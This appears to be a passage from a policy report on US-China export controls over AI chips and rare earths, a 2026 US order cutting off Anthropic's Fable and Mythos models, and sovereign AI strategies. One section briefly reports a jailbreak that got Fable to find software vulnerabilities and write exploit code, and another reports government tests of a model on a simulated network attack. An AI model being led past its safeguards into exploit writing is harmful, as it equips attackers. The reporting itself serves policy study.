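CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it was of little use for keeping technology from China. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it acted alone and asked its allies to follow. China had no comparable control over advanced chips, but it refined about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some are used in the strong magnets in car motors, guided missiles and factory robots.

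By December 2026 both governments had suspended their broadest restrictions but were still using narrower ones. Neither country was in an economic downturn during the sharpest exchanges, in 2025, so the dispute is mainly evidence about political downturns.

### The American chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022. They required licences for selling China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory could not fill Chinese orders instead.

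The US chip rules applied to foreign firms, much as the pipeline sanctions of June 1982 had, but this time allied governments did not order their firms to disobey. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own sales of chipmaking machines in 2023. It probably helped that the machine makers lost less than the turbine makers would have lost by obeying the 1982 sanctions. ASML's sales to China rose after the first chip rules because Chinese factories bought older machines that were still allowed.

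The 2022 rules limited both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as its A100 but had a slower connection. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test and relying on a measure called *total processing performance*, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

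Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, well above the main US export limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but plenty of fast memory.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The day after BIS announced the rule, China responded with Announcement No. 46, which banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in chips, optics and telecoms equipment, and antimony in flame retardants, batteries and some weapons, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

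In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and to export the weights of the most capable AI models. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, countries and companies that accepted security conditions were meant to get access to the best American models and large clusters of chips in return. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

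### Seven metals under licence

On April 2, 2025, Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later, China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 18. It required licences to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and magnets containing them, whatever the destination. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep a magnet working at high temperatures, so car makers cannot easily do without these two elements.

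The ministry had up to 45 working days to decide on each application, and at first it approved few. In May, China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within a month, to $850 a kilogram. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, although Japan was not part of the dispute. By August, magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

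They recovered because the two governments had made a bargain. In Geneva in May they cut their tariffs, and American officials believed that China had also promised to release the metals. When China remained slow to grant licences, Washington stopped sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China approved more licences and the United States lifted the software restrictions. In July Washington also said it would allow sales of the H20, which it had blocked in April. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked that decision to the magnets.

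### October 2025 and the truce

On September 30, 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule. American firms already needed a licence to supply foreign organisations on the US government's Entity List, and the new rule extended this requirement to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It could have covered many thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

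On October 9, China responded with much wider controls than it had imposed in April. It added five more rare earths, refining equipment and know-how, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It also claimed authority over some goods that never passed through China. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export magnets and certain other products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, or $10 of a $10,000 shipment. China would review licence applications involving advanced chips case by case.

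Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and each side suspended its newest measure for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the American suspension into effect on November 10. China suspended the October controls and most of the December 2024 ban.

A year later the two countries extended the truce by only two months. The US suspension runs to January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's pause on new rare earth controls runs to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its suspension of some controls on gallium, germanium and antimony runs to January 27, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues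 suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Many of the older restrictions were never part of the truce.

| Measure | Government | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and equipment | US | October 2022, later tightened | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | China | December 2024 | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
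| Licences for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | In force |
| Affiliates Rule | US | September 2025 | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Wider rare-earth controls, with reach abroad | China | October 2025 | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |
| Export ban on ten US firms | China | June 2026 | No suspension announced |
| Licences for remote access to chips | US | November 2026 | In force |

### Fast pressure and slow pressure

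A company that loses access to new chips still has its old ones. Suppose a Chinese firm's computing power would double every year with free access to American chips and grow by 50 percent a year without them. A month after a cut-off, the firm has about 2 percent less computing power than it would have had. After three years, it has 3.4 times what it started with instead of 8 times, which is 58 percent less.

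Magnets work differently because a factory uses them up. If a car maker holds two months' supply and can get licences for only a quarter of what it needs, it must take three-quarters of a month's supply from its stock each month. The stock runs out in less than three months, and output then falls by three-quarters.

China's hold over rare earths is probably also easier to break than the American hold over advanced chipmaking. Refineries and magnet factories take a few years to build if somebody guarantees them a price, although new mines take much longer. China has been trying to replace ASML's most advanced machines since the Dutch government stopped it from buying them in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype, with a goal of producing working chips in 2028. Chinese restrictions therefore take effect faster than American ones, within weeks, but should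 weaken sooner. Both presidents wanted to settle the dispute before their next meeting, so the faster pressure was more useful, which may explain why Washington gave up so much in 2025.

Both governments mostly use licences, which are more flexible than a ban. Suppose one buyer would lose 40 without the supply and another would lose 10. If the supplier's government demands a concession worth 20 from each, the second buyer will refuse and look elsewhere. With separate licences, the government can demand 20 from the first and 5 from the second, and keep both. It can also supply car factories while refusing arms makers. And because buyers can hope for approval next month, private investors have less reason to pay for a competing refinery.

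Licence applications also provide information, because exporters have to describe their customers and what those customers make. Farrell and Newman called this kind of monitoring the panopticon effect.

A truce over export licences is hard to verify because a government can put pressure on a rival by processing applications slowly and blaming the paperwork. Americans complained for much of May 2025 that China was doing this, but they could not easily prove it because the two countries had not agreed how quickly licences should be issued. Suspending controls may also restore less than it seems to. When China extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities in November 2026, it told exporters that they must still apply for a licence to supply those entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

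### Permission to buy a chip

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would consider each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default. Sellers had to check their customers and have a third party test the chips, and they could send China at most half as many as they sold in the United States.

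By May 11 BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. These figures come from a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

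Few of the chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China had set up its own licensing system for imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was letting ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries but making them keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Beijing's limits probably explain the weak orders more than a lack of demand does, since Nvidia and AMD were unlikely to apply to sell 3.4 million chips without interested buyers.

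In mid-November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even those that Washington had approved. The company could afford to lose those sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue had doubled within a year and that the $130 billion forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China. In an AI bust, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for access to the Chinese market, so a downturn could make the American controls much harder to keep.

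### The tit-for-tat of 2026

The truce did not stop smaller moves. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated for exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China need licences too, a requirement in place since November 2023. China's commerce ministry called this an abuse of export controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

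In June the Pentagon added leading Chinese technology firms to its list of companies with military links. On June 22 China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from selling to the Chinese government. The ten included MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and USA Rare Earth. Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* that China also forbade anyone in any country to pass Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies.

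In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that Beijing protested and said it hoped the two governments would make good use of their new dialogue on AI. On November 9 the two governments extended the truce. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that, besides the export controls, the extension covered Chinese tariffs, port fees and sanctions on 11 more American firms, and American measures against Chinese shipping.

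### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A week later the United States closed a much larger gap, which had let Chinese firms that could not import advanced chips rent time on them over the internet from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. The rule of November 16, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, a small number for AI training. According to Morrison Foerster, operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

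Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so their deadline falls in mid-February 2027, after both parts of the truce are due to expire. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Like the Western Europeans in 1982, these five countries are burdened by a dispute between two others. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, and the limit on remote access does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

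Commerce took the unusual step of announcing in a press release (BIS 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. That fits Bessent's complaint that Commerce, under Lutnick, had been slow to act.

### What each government says it is doing

Washington describes its chip controls as a security measure. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The press release presents the rule as a way to stop firms from getting around existing limits while keeping American technology available for legitimate business.

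Beijing describes the same controls as an attempt to hold back its industry. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China says its own controls protect national security and fulfil its duty to prevent the spread of weapons.

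Both accounts leave out inconvenient facts. The United States let China have the H20 as part of a deal on magnets, though a pure security measure should not be negotiable. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. China objects to American rules that bind companies in third countries, but its own measures of October 2025 and June 2026 also bound such companies. Beijing also charges that Washington broke the truce, but the published American suspension covers only the Affiliates Rule and contains no promise about rented chips. Beijing may be relying on something the two presidents said in private.

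### A weapon that two can use

Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that Washington has to adjust to a world in which other countries also control chokepoints. Their main evidence comes from the spring of 2025. That June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths and could use American dependence as leverage. By then, the administration was withdrawing its own threats in order to get the metals back. Farrell summarises the article in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*.

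Farrell and Newman compare this with the United States' loss of its nuclear monopoly, after which Washington revised its long-term strategy and built institutions to carry it out. They accuse the Trump administration of doing the opposite by making short-term deals, cutting the staff who analyse economic threats and driving away the countries whose firms use American networks.

The first part of the argument has held up well. Within a month of the October 2025 controls, the United States had suspended a rule it had called necessary for national security. The second part is harder to judge. Short-term dealmaking did restart magnet shipments, and a president with a better strategy would still have had no dysprosium in 2025. The November 2026 rule also suggests the government can still write a complicated control, although it came from the Treasury and the National Security Council because of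 a quarrel inside the administration.

Farrell also thinks the original American strategy was a bad bet. Biden administration officials accepted the loss of sales and goodwill partly because they believed AI might soon give one country a decisive and lasting lead. If they were wrong, he argues, much of the case for the chip controls no longer holds. The officials' bet looks better now than it did in 2025 because AI has advanced so fast since he wrote this, but a more valuable lead also gives China more reason to retaliate.

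### Do mutual chokepoints deter escalation?

Until 2025, the United States and China did not deter each other the way nuclear powers do, although each could badly hurt the other. The United States imposed the chip controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024, even though China already dominated rare earths. American officials either doubted that China would use its position or thought the damage would be tolerable.

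Deterrence also failed in the autumn of 2025. Both governments had seen factories close that spring, yet they announced their widest controls so far within ten days of each other. The chokepoints did end the escalation quickly, and the two sides reached the Busan truce about three weeks after the October announcement.

Both governments have since shown more restraint. Meeks noted in July 2026 that the United States had not added a Chinese company to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held back listings for more than a hundred companies, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid escalation with Beijing. China had promised to take necessary measures, but eight days after the remote-access rule it extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

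Each government has avoided measures that would affect thousands of companies at once, such as the Affiliates Rule or a general halt to rare earth exports, but has continued to use lists of named firms and rules about third countries. Similarly, nuclear deterrence kept Washington and Moscow from attacking each other but not from fighting through allies.

Fear of retaliation is only one possible explanation. Trump wanted a trade deal and two successful summits, and might have held back the listings anyway. Beijing was already restricting imports of American chips to help its own chipmakers, so it may not have minded the remote-access rule as much as it said. The two-month extensions are a better sign that both sides feel vulnerable. They let each government threaten to bring back its controls every few weeks without breaking a promise, but they also leave companies unable to plan factories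 around the truce.

### Japan's fifteen years

Japan had faced the same pressure in September 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim and Japan detained the captain. Rare-earth shipments from China to Japan then stalled for about two months. China denied that it had imposed an embargo, and some economists who examined port records found no uniform fall in shipments. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports of the stoppage. China was also cutting its rare-earth export quotas for all countries, and by mid-2011 some rare earths cost more than ten times as much as in early 2010.

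Japan set aside about 100 billion yen to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. It helped companies recycle rare earths and use less of them, built up stocks, and in 2011 backed the Australian mining firm Lynas with $250 million in return for a long-term supply. In 2014 Japan, the United States and the European Union won a WTO case against the Chinese quotas. The share of Japan's rare earths that came from China fell from about 90 percent before the crisis to around 60 percent about a decade later.

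This was a large gain by the formula in the section on coercion. If supplies from different countries are fairly good substitutes (σ = 5), losing 90 percent of them multiplies the cost of the rest by 1.78, while losing 60 percent multiplies it by only 1.26. But these percentages are averages, and Japan still depended on China almost completely for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which is why Suzuki's factory stopped in 2025.

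The scare started a search for substitutes in both the United States and Japan, but only Japan kept paying for it when rare earths became cheap again. High prices in 2011 encouraged Molycorp, an American company, to reopen the Mountain Pass mine in California. Prices then collapsed as buyers economised and Chinese supply returned, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas nearly failed as well, but survived because its Japanese backers were willing to wait for their money.

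### Are the substitutes coming faster now?

Chinese pressure had a stronger effect on Washington in 2025 than in 2010. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it a price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years. The guarantee protects the company from the low prices that ruined Molycorp. China's export ban of June 2026 hit MP Materials too. The ban will slow the company down if its new plants need Chinese equipment or heavy rare earths, so a government that controls a chokepoint can also use it to hold back alternative suppliers.

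China's total chip output rose from 324 billion units in 2022 to 451 billion in 2024, but most of these were simple chips that the American rules never restricted. AI chips are a better test of the rules' effect. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By May 2026, BIS had approved licences for more than four times that number of better chips. China was therefore still short of AI chips more than three years after the first controls, although James describes domestic chips as taking over its market.

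China was subsidising chipmakers in search of substitutes long before 2022, but the controls changed who bought the chips they made. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help a weaker local supplier improve. Once those companies could no longer count on American licences, Huawei had guaranteed customers.

Lutnick defended the H20 sales in 2025 by saying that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. The hegemon in the model by Clayton and colleagues uses the same strategy. Beijing's import licences are the defence the model predicts, since China accepts worse chips today to keep a domestic supplier alive. Japan did much the same by supporting the rare-earth producer Lynas, and it had reason to continue in January 2026, when China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military during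 a quarrel over Taiwan.

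## What did the June 2026 cut-off of American AI models show other countries?

The United States designed its chip controls to hold back a rival, but in June 2026 it issued an order that also affected its allies. For nearly three weeks, nobody outside the country could use the two most capable models made by Anthropic, the American company behind Claude.

The order did not follow a downturn of either kind. The American economy was growing, and none of the reported reasons for the order involved a quarrel with the allies who lost access. But the order gave those allies a reason to prepare for one, and some of their preparations could make an agreement on AI harder to reach.

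### From the order to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos blocked fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that find and fix weaknesses in software.

On Friday afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

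The letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model instead.

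Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that on June 26 Commerce Secretary Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", all of them American, use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models for testing, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed who else could have it.

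The legal basis for the cut-off was doubtful. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had told companies three times since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. If officials can reinterpret the rules this freely, foreign customers will struggle to predict which model they might lose next.

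### A cut-off without a demand

Cyber risk may not have been the only motive. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Fortune (2026) suggests that the real target may have been Anthropic, which Trump had attacked as a left-wing company. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. None of these motives would make the order an attempt to pressure allies.

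In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a firm can keep its access by meeting the hegemon's demand. In June 2026 the American government demanded nothing from the allies, so they could not have kept their access by being more accommodating.

The order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, Chatham House reports. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in Britain had been testing the model.

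Still, the immediate damage was probably small. Fable had been available for only three days, and customers could go back to older models. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would do far more harm.

### How governments and companies responded

In France, the conservative Bruno Retailleau, the centrist Édouard Philippe and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella all called the cut-off a warning about dependence. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He asked Trump not to keep the best models for Americans and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

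Macron hosted a summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, that same week. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) that Macron expected progress within weeks.

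Canada made one of the largest investments after the cut-off. On October 29 it announced that it would put up to $1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian AI company (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* that the money is part of a funding round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion, and that the company promised to stay Canadian.

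Companies mostly looked for a second supplier. Fortune (2026) reported in July that customers now wanted fallback options and that many more American firms were talking about open-source models. Several companies, including Microsoft, were considering how to offer Chinese models, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Many European firms were less keen on buying local, warning that isolation would make them less efficient, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*.

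### Why few countries can build their own frontier models

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. American and Chinese companies also make all fifty top-ranked models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study by two security specialists at the University of Surrey. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a common size for training a frontier model in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts.

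A country that could afford one such cluster would soon need a bigger one. The cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by more since 2020. If a run costs $1 billion now and costs keep rising at the 2.4 rate, a comparable run will cost $2.4 billion next year and $5.8 billion the year after. Woodward and Rogoyski think the growth may be slowing, but experienced researchers are also scarce and expensive.

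Matching an older model is much cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two, even if chips did not improve. So a determined country can build its own model if it accepts being a year or two behind.

Even the richest programmes depend on the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on similar terms. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI, partly for four or five centres with about 100,000 imported chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of such programmes in which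 about 70 percent of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country with its own data centre full of American chips is protected if it loses a cloud service, but it could still be denied the next generation of chips.

### What a smaller budget can buy

Thorsten Holz, a German security researcher quoted by The Decoder, says that digital sovereignty requires only the ability to keep using critical technology during a conflict, not self-sufficiency. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion and recommend a layered strategy in which a country negotiates guarantees of access to frontier models, runs other models on its own territory, shares computing power with its neighbours, trains specialists and fixes ordinary security weaknesses. The costs in the table come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the last column adds what each measure would leave exposed.

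| Measure | Rough cost | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open or licensed models in domestic data centres | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign service | Imported chips |
| Controlling national data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Losing the model |
| Adapting open models to national languages | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global suppliers | Dependence on the original developer |
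| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model | Specialists moving abroad |

This is close to the "managed interdependence" that Tanner and colleagues recommend. Another Brookings analysis, *Middle power AI agency* (2026), argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice. Sharing would help most with computing power and less with access to American models, because Washington could still offer some members better terms than others.

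### Open-weight models as a fallback

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Unlike Fable, a stored copy keeps working whatever the developer's government decides. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

One of them, Kimi K3, came out two weeks after Fable returned. British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models whose safeguards they had switched off. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Defenders who had to rely on it that July would have had a capable system, though a weaker one than the best American models.

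The model is so large that its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. At the prices implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million could therefore buy about thirty to fifty such systems, enough for important government work but not for a whole economy.

Governments can also interfere with this fallback. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next version of an open model. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of such a model, which is true of copies people already have. In July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and groups representing hundreds of technology companies objected. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights themselves and practise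 switching to them.

### Has the cut-off led to costly duplication?

The theory of economic coercion predicts that countries will spend too much on replacements for anything a foreign government might cut off. Satellite navigation is a good precedent. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each paid for their own system, at a total cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars. Some of this duplication was useful, because receivers that combine several systems are more accurate and reliable.

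The evidence on AI is weaker so far. Canada's investment in Cohere and Macron's promise fit the prediction, but most of the large programmes began before June 2026. Britain's £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, for example, opened in April. Governments also want jobs, and models that work well in their own languages. The cut-off probably strengthened support for spending that many of them already wanted.

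Most countries are also duplicating data centres and specialised models rather than frontier training, which is the most expensive part. Switching to a Chinese open-weight model costs even less, but it replaces one foreign dependence with another.

The "doom loop" in the model by Clayton and colleagues may also be weaker for AI than for payments, because an AI system works just as well with fewer users. But American developers would lose revenue if many foreign customers left, and that revenue helps pay for the next AI model.

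### Could guaranteed access help an AI agreement?

Woodward and Rogoyski want the producing states to publish their criteria for restricting models, consult allies in advance, exempt important defenders and offer remedies when access ends. Washington has taken some steps to cooperate with its allies. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with them, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In October the administration withdrew its request that developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until release, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports.

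Washington could reverse both decisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Washington had still not published its new framework for frontier models in mid-October, and that it was unclear whether the framework would let developers share models with foreign governments.

If more countries respond by building frontier models, an agreement to limit such models will have to bind more parties. Suppose each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it that year is 90 percent with two parties and 74 percent with six. The number of pairs that might suspect each other also rises from one to fifteen. The extra countries matter less if they are too far behind to gain a decisive lead, but even then they might oppose limits on publishing weights if they rely on open models as a fallback.

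Guaranteed access to the best models could give countries a reason to join an agreement instead of building their own. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear power. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a country, and its own programme would be worth 4 after costs. If it joins and then loses access, it loses 5 that year. Joining is better only if the country expects the guarantee to hold at least 60 percent of the time.

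A cheap fallback that reduced the loss from 5 to 0 would lower this threshold to 40 percent. Modest self-protection, short of a frontier programme, could therefore make a country more willing to rely on a guarantee.

If a country breaks the agreement, a supplier can cut off its access to an online model more easily than its use of a reactor the supplier has already built. This makes access a useful reward for compliance, but it also makes a promise of continued access hard to trust. Washington could not sensibly promise never to withdraw a model, since one might turn out to be dangerous, but it could promise to apply the same published test to Americans and allies. Americans also lost access in the first two weeks of the cut-off. The release on June 26 was the first step that left allied defenders worse off than American ones.

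## What have states agreed on advanced AI, and how has it held up?

The United States has not promised its allies lasting access to American models, but it has made several small agreements with China about the dangers of AI. The two governments have declared that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. These agreements are not treaties and do not limit what either country may build.

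The downturns in this section are political. Neither country has been in a recession since the AI talks began in 2024, so the record of those talks doesn't show how the agreements would hold up in one.

### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments did not hold a second round before the Biden administration left office.

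Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima that November. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, they agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, after China had reportedly resisted all nuclear talks for months. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting, which makes it the clearest position they have taken together on military AI.

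The promise was also easy to make, because a White House memorandum had forbidden American agencies a month earlier to use AI to get around the existing launch procedures, and there was no sign that China's leaders wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The statement covers only the decision itself, so both countries can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might depend heavily on either.

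### Talks as leverage

Between the Geneva and Lima meetings, China broke off separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control. Officials from the two countries had met in November 2023 for their first such talks in years. In July 2024 China said it would not discuss a second round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

China had gone much further after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. Three days after she landed, it cancelled two regular military meetings and a planned call between senior commanders. It also suspended talks on climate change, drug trafficking, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed that November. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. The telephone lines were already in place,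 but China refused. Senior military contacts did not resume until the end of 2023.

Both suspensions were a form of linkage. Talks are convenient to withhold because a government loses little by stopping them. If a dialogue is worth 0.1 a year to Beijing and the discount factor is 0.8, all its future meetings together are worth 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4. Beijing would then gain by ending the dialogue if the show of anger were worth 0.5. It would lose even less by suspending the dialogue temporarily. Washington has usually cared more about crisis channels than Beijing has, partly because some Chinese strategists think these channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

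China still agreed to the Lima statement, which also concerned nuclear weapons, four months after it stopped the arms-control consultations. The consultations might have led to questions about China's growing arsenal, but the statement did not require China to answer any.

### From Beijing to Washington

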